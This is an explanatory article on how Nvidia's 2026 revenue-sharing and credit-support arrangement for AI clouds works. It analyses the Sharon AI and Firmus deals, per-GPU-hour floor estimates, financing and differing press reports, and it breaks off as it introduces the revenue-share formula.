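# Nvidia's July 2026 revenue-sharing and credit-support offer to AI clouds: how its terms work

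## Before June 2026: why smaller AI clouds could not borrow to buy chips

On 1 July 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an optional arrangement for companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a company's capacity if nobody else does, so that lenders will finance the purchase. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the revenue that the capacity earns above the promised level. The company still pays the usual price for the hardware.

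Nvidia calls these companies AI clouds, while much of the press calls them neoclouds. Fortune (2026) describes them as building and operating data centres for AI models in competition with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They often buy their chips with borrowed money. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud, has to publish its accounts because it trades on Nasdaq, and those accounts are the easiest place to see why small AI clouds had such trouble borrowing.

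### What an AI cloud sells, and what it pays for first

An AI cloud rents out AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), and usually charges by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. *AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that a one-month contract for Nvidia's H200 chip cost about $2.50 per GPU-hour in the second quarter of 2025. At that price, a chip rented for every hour of the year brings in about $21,900, and a cluster of 10,000 brings in $219 million. If a fifth of the hours go unsold, the cloud loses about $44 million of that revenue but still owes the same rent on its building and interest on its loan.

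Customers can buy hours as they need them and pay afterwards. Larger customers sign offtake contracts, which commit them to buying a set amount of computing capacity over a set period. These contracts are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave gets most of its revenue from committed contracts, which average about five years according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

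Before a customer can run anything, the cloud has to pay for the chips, the network that links them, storage, and a building with enough electricity and cooling. In 2025 CoreWeave spent $10.3 billion on property and equipment, mostly servers and networking gear, which was about twice its revenue of $5.1 billion. Running the data centres cost another $1.5 billion, with rent and power among the main items. CoreWeave roughly broke even before interest, with an operating loss of $46 million, but $1.2 billion in interest left it with a loss of $1.2 billion for the year.

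Operations generated $3.1 billion of cash that year, helped by customers who paid upfront. Lenders and shareholders had to cover the remaining $7 billion or so of the equipment bill. A new cloud with no revenue has to raise the full cost of its equipment from outside sources.

### The five-year template

CoreWeave borrows mainly through delayed-draw term loans, which it draws in stages as it builds. A customer first signs a multi-year take-or-pay contract, and CoreWeave pledges the contract's payments and the equipment that will serve it as collateral. The customer's payments repay the debt, and CoreWeave keeps what is left over. At the end of 2025, it owed $9.7 billion on such loans. In its annual report, CoreWeave says the pledged payments come "generally from investment grade counterparties", meaning companies whose credit ratings imply a low risk of default.

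Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, also from SemiAnalysis, found the same template across the industry. They reported that lenders would finance a cluster only if an investment-grade hyperscaler, a giant technology company such as Microsoft, Google or Meta, had signed or guaranteed the offtake contract. Five years was the most common term. Outside those limits, they wrote, willingness to lend "drops off almost entirely".

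A loan backed by Meta's commitment to a cloud appeals to a bank because the bank can assess whether Meta will pay its bills for five years, without having to predict what an hour on a 2026 chip will rent for in 2030. CoreWeave has one such loan, for $8.5 billion. The cloud might still build the cluster late or run it badly, so the lender charges somewhat more than it would charge Meta.

For a newcomer the template creates a circle, which Nishball and colleagues break down roughly as follows:

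- To get a loan, the cloud needs a customer with a high credit rating.
- To win that customer, it needs equity (money from shareholders), because it has to show that it can pay the deposits on the equipment. But investors want to see a customer and a lender in place before they put the equity in.
- To rent space in a data centre, it needs to show the landlord both a solid customer and a loan. The alternative is to build a data centre itself, which takes still more capital.

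Even CoreWeave had to provide letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, before several of its data-centre providers would sign a lease.

Some clouds do get out of the circle, which Nishball and colleagues credit to clever deal structures, private equity firms that introduce the parties to one another, and a willingness on all sides to take risks. It was also possible to borrow without a customer's contract. In 2025 CoreWeave sold $6.4 billion of notes whose repayment depends on the company as a whole rather than on any one contract. But that kind of debt carries a much higher interest rate, and a small cloud with a short record would pay more than CoreWeave does. Most smaller clouds therefore could not borrow at a rate that left the project worth doing.

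The gap between large and small AI clouds has widened since. Fortune reported that by August 2026 CoreWeave had a $104.2 billion backlog of contracted work it had yet to bill, more than three times the figure a year earlier. CoreWeave can show those contracts to lenders.

Even for clouds that fit the template, the supply of guarantees is also limited, because each one uses up some of a hyperscaler's own capacity to borrow. Nishball and colleagues forecast more than $7 trillion of outstanding AI debt by 2029 and argue that hyperscalers cannot guarantee all of it. The forecast comes from SemiAnalysis's own models of chip shipments and construction, but even if the debt were much smaller, the template would still depend on a handful of companies.

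### Customers who want a year or less

Start-ups and inference companies (firms that run finished AI models for other businesses) are the customers who fit the template worst. A start-up with venture capital may have plenty of cash, but according to Nishball and colleagues, it wants a large cluster for a short time, so that it can get to its next funding round and then buy more. The big AI laboratories can commit for three years or longer, but inference companies refuse to sign for more than one year and would rather go without the chips.

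If a cloud takes out a five-year loan and rents the chips to an inference company for one year, the rental contract covers only the first year of the loan. After that, repayment depends on whether the cloud can find another customer and at what price, and a lender has few ways of judging either. Clouds and their customers negotiate rental prices privately, and there is no active derivatives market where a lender could see an expected price or insure against a fall.

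Prices can also move quickly. In June 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, opened its own cloud service for developers and charged $1.99 per GPU-hour for its MI300X chip, while other clouds that had bought the chip from AMD were asking about $3. Chen and colleagues expected those clouds would have to cut their prices to about $2. A five-year contract, unlike a one-year contract, protects a lender from this kind of one-third drop.

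In its announcement, Nvidia emphasized a different problem, writing that emerging AI companies had found "even long-term commitments insufficient to unlock financing for compute". On this account, a bank would refuse to lend even against a start-up's five-year contract, because nobody can be confident that the start-up will exist in year four. Both explanations probably hold. A one-year contract is too short for the lender, and a five-year contract with an unrated start-up is too risky. Persuading start-ups to sign for longer would therefore not have solved the problem, because someone with a good credit rating had to back the capacity.

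By mid-2026 Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few AI clouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of these demanded prepayment of up to 100% of the contract's value. Start-ups that could not accept such terms signed for longer than they wanted, rented fewer chips or different ones, or accepted a start date far in the future. In the most extreme cases, the prepayment covered all the cluster's hardware, and the cloud put in no cash. The start-up was then in effect financing the cloud in place of a bank, using money that investors had given it to build a business.

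The prepayment figure comes only from SemiAnalysis, which sells lenders a rental price index and advice on AI clouds, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that lenders lack information. But its general picture fits CoreWeave's accounts, in which upfront payments from customers were the main reason operating cash flow rose in 2025. A cloud that could collect a full year's rent in advance had little need for a bank loan, so the financing gap hurt renters and the clouds whose customers could not pay that way.

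This was also a problem for Nvidia, because hyperscalers design chips that compete with its own. If only the hyperscalers' customers and suppliers can get loans, Nvidia is left selling to a few powerful buyers.

### Earlier promises to take unsold capacity

Chipmakers had begun backing AI clouds with their own credit a year earlier. AMD started from a weaker position than Nvidia. Chen and colleagues found that very few clouds specialised in AMD chips, while more than a hundred specialised in Nvidia's, and the scarcity kept AMD rental prices high. A one-month contract for AMD's MI300X cost about $2.50 per GPU-hour, the same as for Nvidia's H200, but they estimated that the MI300X had to cost between $2.10 and $2.40 to compete on reasoning tasks. Clouds had little incentive to buy AMD chips that they might not be able to rent out.

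AMD responded by telling Amazon, Oracle, DigitalOcean, Vultr, TensorWave, Crusoe and others that if they bought more of its chips, it would rent back a significant part of the capacity on long-term contracts for its own software development. Nvidia already rented large clusters from its customers for internal work. AMD also promised some AI clouds that it would rent any capacity they could not sell. To a lender, a long-term rental is ordinary income from the first day. The promise to take unsold capacity may never produce income, but it is valuable because it protects the cloud against having capacity it cannot sell. (Nishball and colleagues, summarising the AMD deals a year later, did not separate the two arrangements and described the rental as conditional throughout.) Chen and colleagues thought that a cloud with AMD's promise might be a safer business than one that rented out Nvidia chips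 on short contracts without such protection.

By February 2026 a bank was reportedly lending in reliance on such a promise. Reuters' *AMD to backstop $300 million Crusoe loan, The Information reports* (2026) relays unnamed sources' account of a Goldman Sachs loan to Crusoe, an AI cloud start-up, with AMD's chips and related equipment as collateral. Reuters calls AMD's part a loan guarantee but describes a lease. If Crusoe cannot find customers, AMD leases the chips back, and Crusoe can use the rent to pay Goldman Sachs.

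The previous autumn, Nvidia had made a larger promise of this type to CoreWeave, which disclosed it in a regulatory filing on 15 September 2025. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that the agreement is worth $6.3 billion and requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave does not sell to its own customers through 2032. Bloomberg traces the deal to April 2023, and CoreWeave's annual report lists a master services agreement with Nvidia dated 10 April of that year. Nvidia said it signed to guarantee that AI computing capacity would be available when needed.

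This arrangement was a supplement for CoreWeave, which already had the investment-grade customers that its lenders wanted. Spread evenly to the end of 2032, the $6.3 billion comes to a little under $1 billion a year, and the total is less than a tenth of the $66.8 billion backlog that CoreWeave reported for the end of 2025. Nvidia was by then CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and buyer of last resort, an overlap that critics call circular financing.

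Nvidia then began helping CoreWeave with data centres as well as chips. It bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares, according to *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised CoreWeave. Under the framework, the two companies intend to use Nvidia's financial strength to help CoreWeave procure land, power and buildings faster, for more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. This help still went to a cloud that could already borrow.

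The 2026 offer extends the promise to buy unsold capacity so that it covers clouds serving start-ups and other businesses outside the five-year template. It also charges the cloud for that promise. In the AMD and CoreWeave deals, the chipmaker reportedly gained chip sales and sometimes computing time for its own engineers. Under the new offer, Nvidia says it collects its usual payment for the hardware plus a share of what the cloud earns by renting out the supported capacity, the part of the data centre that the agreement covers. It takes that share only from revenue above the floor, the minimum that its take-or-pay promise guarantees. The guarantee therefore earns Nvidia the most when the cloud rents out its chips at good prices and never has to use it.

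## June 2026: the first two agreements, with Sharon AI and Firmus

Two AI clouds signed up before Nvidia announced the offer. Sharon AI, an Australian company listed on Nasdaq, disclosed its agreement on 12 June 2026. Firmus, an Australian start-up that began as a Bitcoin miner, followed on 29 June. Both companies described a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model", and in July Nvidia named them among the first to use it. Sharon AI, which has to report to public shareholders, has given much more detail about its terms than Firmus has.

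### Sharon AI's 40,000 chips

Sharon AI signed a six-year agreement with Nvidia. It will install up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 72 megawatts of new data-centre capacity in Australia, and rent them to start-ups, businesses and university researchers. In its June press release, the company wrote that Nvidia would share in the revenue from the "supported capacity", but it did not give a dollar value for Nvidia's promise.

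James Manning, Sharon AI's chief executive, said on the company's August 2026 earnings call that the deal carried $4.9 billion of minimum revenue, or an average of $817 million a year. He thought commentators had misunderstood the guarantee, which he called "a floor, not a ceiling". He also thought there might be a chance to expand the programme if the first 40,000 chips went well.

The chips will go into rented space in Melbourne, because Sharon AI leases its data centres instead of building them. Manning expected to install them in the first half of 2027 and to bill for all of them by the third quarter. He said the guarantee would cover the first six years of the deployed hardware, which would take it into 2033.

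Sharon AI plans to rent most of this capacity to model builders and inference companies on take-or-pay contracts of three to five years, and to keep a small part for short-notice rental. These contracts are longer than one might expect, since Nishball and colleagues list rentals of under a year among Nvidia's aims for the programme. Manning said that customers were asking for long terms, and that moving a customer with 4,000 or 5,000 chips on and off the network takes a lot of work. A three-year contract covers only half of the six years, but a lender can count on Nvidia's floor for the other half.

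The contract was still private in early August. BamSEC's *SharonAI Holdings Inc*, which lists the material contracts the company has filed with regulators, had no Nvidia agreement. The one redacted services agreement on the list predates the Nvidia deal. Outsiders therefore can't check what obliges Nvidia to start paying. For example, Sharon AI might have to show that it looked for customers first, or it might be free to turn down a customer who offers less than the floor. Outsiders also can't check the terms on early termination, rival chips or late delivery.

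Late delivery could matter a lot. *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026), an analysis for Second Order, explains that Sharon AI can bill a customer only after the customer has tested and accepted a cluster. In the quarter to September 2026, the company had about $9.6 billion of contracts but booked $9.9 million of revenue. Sean attributes the gap mainly to this step. If Nvidia's promise also starts at acceptance, it protects Sharon AI against chips that nobody rents, but not against chips that arrive late or fail their tests.

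### The floor per GPU-hour

Sean gives a more exact floor of $4.88 billion. That is $122,000 for each of the 40,000 chips over the six years, or an average of about $2.32 per GPU-hour across 52,560 hours.

Sharon AI did disclose the price of another contract, which allows a check on this method. Sharon AI's second-quarter results (2026) include a five-year, $373 million contract for 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are closely related to the GB300. The same division gives $4.16 per GPU-hour, and Manning described the price as "over $4", so the method seems sound.

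The $2.32 is also close to the six-year average of $2.36 in a hypothetical floor from Nishball and colleagues, who placed it towards the low end of what clouds would negotiate. Their floor starts at $3.68 in the first year and falls because older chips rent for less. Sharon AI has given only an average, so its floor could be well above $2.32 in 2027 and well below it by 2032.

These figures assume that the promise covers every chip. If it covered three quarters of them, the same $4.88 billion would come to $3.09 per covered GPU-hour, and if it covered half, $4.64. The phrase "supported capacity" could allow partial coverage, but half seems unlikely. A floor of $4.64 would exceed both the record price Sharon AI had just obtained and the roughly $4.00 that Nishball and colleagues give for a six-year, fixed-price GB300 rental. Sharon AI would earn more by leaving the chips to Nvidia than by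 finding customers, and Nvidia would have little or no revenue above the floor to share. For the average floor to stay below $4, the promise has to cover at least 58% of the chips. Manning applied the $4.9 billion to all 40,000 chips, which suggests full coverage.

Nvidia's total guarantee probably shrinks if Sharon AI installs fewer than the maximum of 40,000 chips, because Manning tied the guarantee to the hardware deployed. If Sharon AI installed only 30,000 chips and Nvidia still owed the full amount, the floor would rise to about $3.10.

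Nvidia's floor is roughly 30% below what Sharon AI's other customers pay. In August the company had 120 megawatts under contract, worth $8.8 billion. Subtracting Nvidia's 72 megawatts and $4.9 billion leaves 48 megawatts and about $3.9 billion, mostly on five-year terms. Those other customers therefore pay roughly $16 million per megawatt per year, compared with about $11 million under Nvidia's floor. The comparison is rough because the contracts differ in chips and storage.

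It also means that Nvidia's promise made up more than half of the contract total that Sharon AI reported in August. The company defines that total as customers' committed spending under binding contracts. Nvidia's commitment fits the definition, but according to Nishball and colleagues, neither Nvidia nor the clouds intend to use the commitment. The June press release described 102 of the company's 132 megawatts as "contracted to end customers". Only 60 of the 132 megawatts were outside the Nvidia deal, so at least 42 of the 102 were backed by Nvidia and had no end customer yet. When Sharon AI announces customers for the Melbourne chips, a step Manning calls "recontracting", those customers will be taking capacity that the company has already counted.

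### How Sharon AI raised the rest

Nvidia's promise provides no upfront money for chips. Sharon AI raised about $2.2 billion for all its sites between December 2025 and August 2026, mostly through two sales of securities.

In April, Sharon AI sold $350 million of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Oaktree Capital Management* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised the lead investor, says the money was for chips, networking and cloud deployments. In June, the month of the Nvidia deal, Sharon AI raised another $1.6 billion. About $900 million came from shares and from warrants that investors paid for almost entirely in advance, and $700 million came from convertible notes at 4.75% interest. Investors paid about $69 per share, and on 7 August the shares traded at $49.79.

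At the end of June the company had $1.86 billion in cash, and it had prepaid $311 million for equipment in the first half of the year. It did not yet have the large loans that Nvidia's guarantee is meant to make possible. In August Manning said that debt talks were "very advanced" and that lenders had finished their technical checks, but he would not discuss the price. For the first two months, therefore, shareholders and noteholders provided the money alongside Nvidia's guarantee.

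Sharon AI had also arranged two smaller credit facilities in January, before its deal with Nvidia. USD.AI, a lender that runs its credit system on a blockchain, approved up to $500 million. Sharon AI described this loan as asset-backed and non-recourse, meaning the lender can take the chips if the borrower defaults but cannot claim the company's other assets.

Digital Alpha, an investment firm that works closely with the network equipment maker Cisco, offered Sharon AI up to $200 million. Sharon AI first called this an "equity and revenue share investment". In its 2025 results, Sharon AI (2026) described the full $200 million as a revenue-share facility and listed Digital Alpha's purchase of convertible notes separately. Under a revenue-share facility, an investor provides money and collects a percentage of later revenue instead of fixed interest.

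Sharon AI has therefore agreed to share revenue with both Nvidia and Digital Alpha. Nvidia gets nothing when the chips earn only the floor price, but Digital Alpha would still collect money if its share came from total revenue. Suppose it received 5% of everything the Melbourne chips earned (an illustrative figure, not a reported term). At the floor price, the chips would earn $813 million a year and Digital Alpha would take about $41 million of it. A lender counting on all $813 million for repayment would be short by that amount, so it would want Digital Alpha to rank behind it or have no claim on these chips.

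The problem may not have arisen by July, because Sharon AI had probably not drawn on either of its January facilities. Its cash-flow statement for the first half of 2026 shows about $2.1 billion from shares, warrants and convertible notes, but lists no proceeds from either facility. After June, the company had less need to draw on them.

### Firmus and the Batam campus

Firmus's project, a 360-megawatt campus on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, has five times the power of Sharon AI's and will hold up to 170,000 Nvidia chips. According to BTW Media's *Firmus and DayOne build Nvidia-backed Batam AI campus*, the Singapore company DayOne is building the site, which should open in the first quarter of 2027. Firmus designed Batam for many smaller AI companies, whereas its Australian projects serve hyperscalers. Its partnership with Nvidia lasts eight years, and Quartz (2026) reported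 that it runs through 2034.

Firmus attached a much larger sum to its deal, and press reports described that sum differently. The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* described up to $30 billion in "expected offtake". The Tech Capital wrote that the money would come from committed agreements, based on "existing customer commitments", which sounds like contracts already signed.

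The company's wording, carried in TelecomTV's *Firmus to build 170,000 GPU AI factory campus with NVIDIA*, falls between the two. Based on customer commitments, Firmus "expects to receive" between $25 billion and $30 billion from committed offtake agreements in the first six years. That sentence does not include the word "existing". It is best read as an income forecast based on customer commitments, though Firmus did not disclose their size or who made them. A total of signed contracts would also be unlikely to have a $5 billion range, although prices that depend on delivery dates could produce one.

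Nvidia might be one of the customers with a commitment, since Sharon AI counts it that way. But the hourly prices suggest that the $25 billion to $30 billion is probably not just Nvidia's floor. If all 170,000 chips ran for six full years, the forecast would come to between $2.80 and $3.36 per GPU-hour. Firmus will receive the chips in stages through 2027 and 2028, so they cannot all run that long, and revenue per hour would have to be higher to reach the forecast.

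The table shows how much this matters if the chips arrive at an even pace over those two years. The result depends on whether the six years begin when the campus opens or when the companies announced the partnership.

| Assumption | Price per GPU-hour at $25 billion | Price per GPU-hour at $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All chips run for six full years | $2.80 | $3.36 |
| Staged delivery, six years from January 2027 | $3.36 | $4.03 |
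| Staged delivery, six years from the end of June 2026 | $3.73 | $4.48 |

With staged delivery, the price is close to the roughly $4.00 that customers could pay to rent a GB300 for six years in mid-2026. A floor at Sharon AI's average of $2.32 would bring in only about $17 billion on the assumptions in the second row. Firmus may have a higher floor, especially as many of its chips will be from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, which should rent for more. The simpler explanation is that the forecast includes what Firmus hopes customers will pay above the floor. In that case, it isn't comparable to Sharon AI's $4.88 billion, which is a minimum.

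Firmus had raised less money than Sharon AI for a far bigger project. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) reported in April that the investment firm Coatue had led the latest round, which valued Firmus at $5.5 billion and brought its fundraising over six months to $1.35 billion. Nvidia also invested in the round, so it is Firmus's shareholder, supplier and guarantor, as it is CoreWeave's.

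That money also had to fund Firmus's projects in Australia and Singapore. Even if all of it went to Batam, it would come to about $7,900 for each of the 170,000 chips, compared with the roughly $34,000 Sharon AI had raised for each of the 64,000 chips it planned to have running by mid-2027. Firmus, which later abandoned a share listing, would have to raise most of the cost of its chips from lenders, customers' prepayments or new investors, so it depended more than Sharon AI did on banks accepting Nvidia's promise.

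## 1 July 2026: what Nvidia announced, and which costs are deferred

Nvidia announced the offer in a blog post co-written by Colette Kress, then its finance chief. A cloud using the offer still pays for its chips when it buys them. It borrows much of the money from outside lenders and repays them over several years, so after the sale Nvidia receives only its share of the revenue. Because the post was vague, several early news reports described these payments differently.

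### What the post promised and left out

Nvidia's post gives the commercial terms in two sentences. AI clouds buy Nvidia's equipment under "a revenue-sharing and credit-support model" and use it to serve AI start-ups, businesses and software vendors. Nvidia earns "standard product revenue" plus a share of what the clouds earn on the supported capacity. The rest of the post mostly describes the demand for computing power, the first two projects, and the benefit to renters, who can get chips without finding a site, securing electricity or waiting for construction.

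Sharon AI's press release of 12 June had already set out the same terms in nearly the same words, so the two companies probably agreed on the text. Sharon AI added that the deal gave it "a capital-efficient path to scale". This suggests that it expected to put up less of its own money, though the phrase doesn't show who would put up the rest.

Nvidia left out almost everything a cloud would need to judge whether the offer was worth taking:

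- The percentage of revenue that Nvidia takes.
- The floor price, or any sign that there is a floor. The words "take-or-pay" and "minimum" do not appear.
- How long an agreement lasts. Sharon AI had already given six years for its own.
- Which clouds qualify and how they apply. Both of the first projects use DSX, Nvidia's data-centre design, but Nvidia did not say whether that is a condition. The post ends by telling companies that want computing power to contact Sharon AI and Firmus.
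- When a cloud has to pay for the hardware, and when it has to pay Nvidia's share.

The post doesn't mention the floor, so it could be misread as giving Nvidia a share of every dollar the supported chips earn. If a chip rents for $4 an hour and the floor is $2.32, Nvidia's percentage applies only to the $1.68 above the floor. Nishball and colleagues described the floor on 6 July, and Kress confirmed it on 26 August in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026; Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027).

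The post also has nothing about data-centre rent. Nishball and colleagues reported that Nvidia had also started guaranteeing data-centre leases, because a cloud with a guarantee on its chips can still struggle to find a building for them.

### Other ways to pay for the chips

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* calls the offer an "optional financing vehicle". Nvidia's post does not use the word "optional", but nothing in it changes the company's ordinary sales. A cloud can still borrow against another customer's contract or buy the chips with its own money.

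Kress presented the offer as an alternative to the usual loan against one customer's long-term contract. Nishball and colleagues argue that a cloud that can get a six-year contract at a fixed price does not need Nvidia's guarantee and would not want to give up part of its revenue for it.

Besides its agreement with Nvidia, Sharon AI announced two five-year take-or-pay contracts. The first, worth $950 million, is with a global technology company. The second, worth $1.32 billion, is with an AI laboratory that will anchor Sharon AI's expansion into New Zealand. The company lists both contracts separately from the Nvidia deal.

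Buying outright is possible in principle but very expensive. Kress told investors that Nvidia's revenue opportunity is about $25 billion per gigawatt for data centres with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. At that rate, Nvidia's equipment for the 72 megawatts in Melbourne would cost about $1.8 billion, or $45,000 per chip. Sharon AI's cash at the end of June would just about have covered that, leaving almost nothing for the other 24,000 or so chips it planned to run by mid-2027. Most small clouds have far less cash.

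Limited supply may also make clouds feel less free to refuse the revenue share. Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia doubling its sales in the next fiscal year, but that shortages would limit growth to about 70%. A cloud that refused might therefore worry about waiting longer for chips, though Nvidia has not said that clouds in the programme get theirs sooner.

### What the press reported in early July

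The first news reports disagreed about who gives Nvidia a share of revenue, and what they get for it.

The most unusual account came from Bloomberg. In *Nvidia offers revenue sharing model for aspiring AI start-ups*, Savov (2026) wrote that Nvidia was "granting token credits to developers in exchange for a share of their future sales". Companies that run AI models often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so token credits would amount to prepaid use of a model. In this account, Nvidia deals directly with the start-up, and Nvidia's income depends on the start-up's product sales.

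Kress's post does not describe token credits. It mentions tokens only as the output of AI data centres, and the word "credit" appears only in "credit-support". Savov gave no other source for the token credits, so the claim may come from conflating tokens with credit support. When Kress explained the structure in August, she described a guarantee to clouds and did not mention token credits.

Tom's Hardware repeated the claim, attributing it to Bloomberg, and wrote that "cash-poor AI companies" would trade part of their future earnings for tokens. The same article also explained that Nvidia takes a percentage of the clouds' income, which is a different arrangement because the clouds pay. Outlook Business' *No Cash for GPUs?* (2026) also cited Bloomberg, but described the cloud providers as giving up revenue.

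The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) correctly identifies who pays but is wrong about when. It reports that clouds could get large volumes of chips in exchange for a share of the revenue, "rather than paying the full cost upfront", which makes the revenue share sound like a substitute for part of the price. But the article later says that Nvidia also collects its standard product revenue, and that "the chips still cost what they cost". It likens the arrangement to vendor financing, in which a seller lends its customer the money for a purchase or lets the customer pay in instalments.

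The Next Web was right in one sense, because a cloud that borrows three quarters of the price does not have to put up the full amount itself. But the lender supplies those three quarters, and Nvidia still receives the whole price.

The Information's account held up best. Chen (2026) relayed it for the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*. According to that account, Nvidia was offering financial guarantees to emerging clouds in exchange for a share of their future cloud revenue. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia launches revenue-sharing AI cloud financing*, stayed close to Nvidia's own wording and also reported that the clouds would buy the hardware and Nvidia would receive its usual revenue from the sale.

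### Whether Nvidia waits for its money

The term "standard product revenue" leaves open when Nvidia gets paid. A company normally records revenue when it delivers the goods, even if the customer has months to pay. Nvidia could record the revenue from a chip in March and collect the cash in September.

Kress's remarks in August closed most of that gap. She said that Nvidia gets paid "once on the hardware sale" and again through its share of the rental revenue, and she described the hardware as a one-time purchase. She also said that independent investors and lenders assess every deal on its merits, and that "we're not making loans". Letting a cloud pay for its chips over six years out of rental income would in effect be a loan. Her statements still allow for ordinary trade credit, where a buyer has some weeks to pay after delivery.

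Nvidia gave some customers longer to pay. Kress said its days sales outstanding, a measure of how long it waits for payment, had risen to 60. With $96 billion of revenue in the quarter, that means customers owed Nvidia more than $60 billion. She attributed the rise to large purchases, delivered over several quarters, by "certain investment-grade customers", whom she did not name. Sharon AI and Firmus are unlikely to be among them, because Nvidia designed the revenue-sharing offer for clouds that lenders don't consider safe enough on their own.

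Sharon AI's accounts also show no sign of deferred payment. The company was prepaying for equipment in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it owed only $32 million in trade and other payables. This is weak evidence about the Melbourne chips, because Sharon AI had signed the Nvidia agreement less than three weeks earlier and would not have received many of them. Still, neither Nvidia nor its two partners has disclosed longer payment terms for a cloud in the programme.

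### The order of payments

No one has published a payment schedule for a supported data centre, but Kress's remarks, Sharon AI's accounts and the structure that Nishball and colleagues describe suggest a likely order of payments.

| Step | Who pays whom | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The cloud pays its equipment suppliers, mainly with shareholders' money | Documented for Sharon AI as a company, inferred for the Melbourne chips |
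| Loan drawdown | Outside lenders pay the cloud | Kress confirmed the use of outside capital. The timing is inferred |
| Hardware payment | The cloud pays the rest of the price to Nvidia or to a supplier that sells Nvidia's systems | Kress confirmed that Nvidia is paid on the sale. The due date is inferred |
| First rental income | Customers pay the cloud once they have accepted a cluster | Documented for Sharon AI's customer contracts |
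| Debt service | The cloud pays its lenders interest and principal | Inferred from how lenders usually finance chips |
| Revenue share | The cloud pays Nvidia a percentage of revenue above the floor | The share is documented. The payment dates are inferred |

Nishball and colleagues expect lenders to provide 70% to 80% of the cost of a cluster that Nvidia backs. For Melbourne's $1.8 billion of Nvidia equipment, that would be roughly $1.26 billion to $1.44 billion. Sharon AI would have to find the remaining $360 million to $540 million, plus the cost of anything Nvidia does not sell, such as storage.

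The deposit comes early because the equipment takes time to arrive. Manning said that Sharon AI usually waits 12 to 14 weeks for GB300 chips and longer for networking equipment, according to MarketBeat. To start installing in January 2027, the company would have to order its first chips by about the start of October 2026. Manning also mentioned equipment makers and the reseller WWT as partners that help Sharon AI obtain chips. If Sharon AI buys the Melbourne chips through one of them, that partner may pay Nvidia, and Sharon AI's payment terms would be with the partner.

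Sharon AI did obtain a loan at around that time, though probably not the one for Melbourne. Sina Finance's *SHARONAI：SHARON AI获得3.56亿美元GPU* (2026) reported on 1 October that the company had secured $356 million of GPU-backed debt at a fixed interest rate of 9.95%. It linked the loan to Sharon AI's plan to deploy more than 68,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2027, which presumably include the 40,000 in Melbourne. But $356 million is only about a fifth of the estimated cost of the Melbourne equipment. The interest rate is also close to the roughly 10% that CoreWeave pays on unsecured bonds, and Nishball and colleagues expected loans guaranteed by Nvidia to be cheaper than that. The loan may therefore be for other sites, or it may be a first, expensive part of a larger package.

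The hardest period for a cloud is between paying for the hardware and collecting the first rent. If Sharon AI borrowed $1.35 billion at 8%, roughly the middle of the range Nishball and colleagues expected, each three-month delay in collecting rent would add $27 million of interest. Its lenders might let it postpone interest until customers start paying, as lenders to construction projects often do, but Sharon AI has disclosed no such term.

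Sharon AI's other sites already show this wait. On 30 September the company had $1.39 billion of construction in progress and only $89 million of technology equipment in service, according to Sean. Most of that construction is probably for other customers' clusters, because those are due to start earning before Melbourne does. Customers have also put up about $0.8 billion in deposits, but that money typically stays in escrow until the customer accepts the cluster. Sharon AI can't use money in escrow to pay for the chips, so it needs lenders and shareholders even when customers pay early.

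Once rent comes in, the cloud has to pay both its lenders and Nvidia. Neither Nvidia nor its partners have published which is paid first. The table puts debt service before the revenue share because a lender would want to be paid first. Since Nvidia's share comes out of revenue, not profit, a cloud with high power bills could owe Nvidia money in a year when it makes a loss.

The revenue share works more like a fee for Nvidia's guarantee than a "payment later". A deferred payment is part of the price, and the buyer owes it whatever happens. The cloud has already paid the full price and owes the share only if its chips earn enough. It does spread the cost of its loan over time, and pays interest to do so.

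### What the start-up pays

The AI cloud signs the agreement with Nvidia, buys the chips and owes the debt. The start-up is the cloud's customer and pays it under a rental contract. Nothing in Nvidia's descriptions of the offer gives Nvidia a claim on the start-up's sales.

For example, a start-up that rents 1,000 chips for a year at $4 per chip per hour pays the cloud about $35 million. If those chips are part of the supported capacity, the cloud pays Nvidia a percentage of the revenue above the floor. If the start-up's own sales then double, Nvidia gets nothing extra unless the start-up rents more chips or pays more for them. Under Bloomberg's version, Nvidia would have received a share of the added sales.

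The offer could increase the computing capacity that start-ups can rent, because the clouds that serve them would find it easier to borrow. Quartz (2026) described the programme as a way for start-ups to get computing power without financing the hardware, but that is true of renting from any cloud.

The start-up does not necessarily get to pay later either. Sharon AI's customers commit to years of payments and put down deposits before they can use a chip. In the July post, Nvidia wrote that AI companies "need commercial flexibility" as their products move from pilot to production, and named Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of where demand is heading. It did not say that any of the three had signed up. It also did not say that clouds in the programme must offer shorter contracts or smaller deposits, so the cloud and the start-up still have to negotiate those terms.

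## July 2026: how Nvidia's share of revenue is calculated

Nvidia takes its percentage only from what customers pay above the floor, and the cloud keeps the rest. On Nvidia's August earnings call, Kress did not give the floor or the percentage, so the most detailed worked example still comes from Nishball and colleagues.

### The formula

Call the price of a GPU-hour P, the floor F and Nvidia's percentage s.

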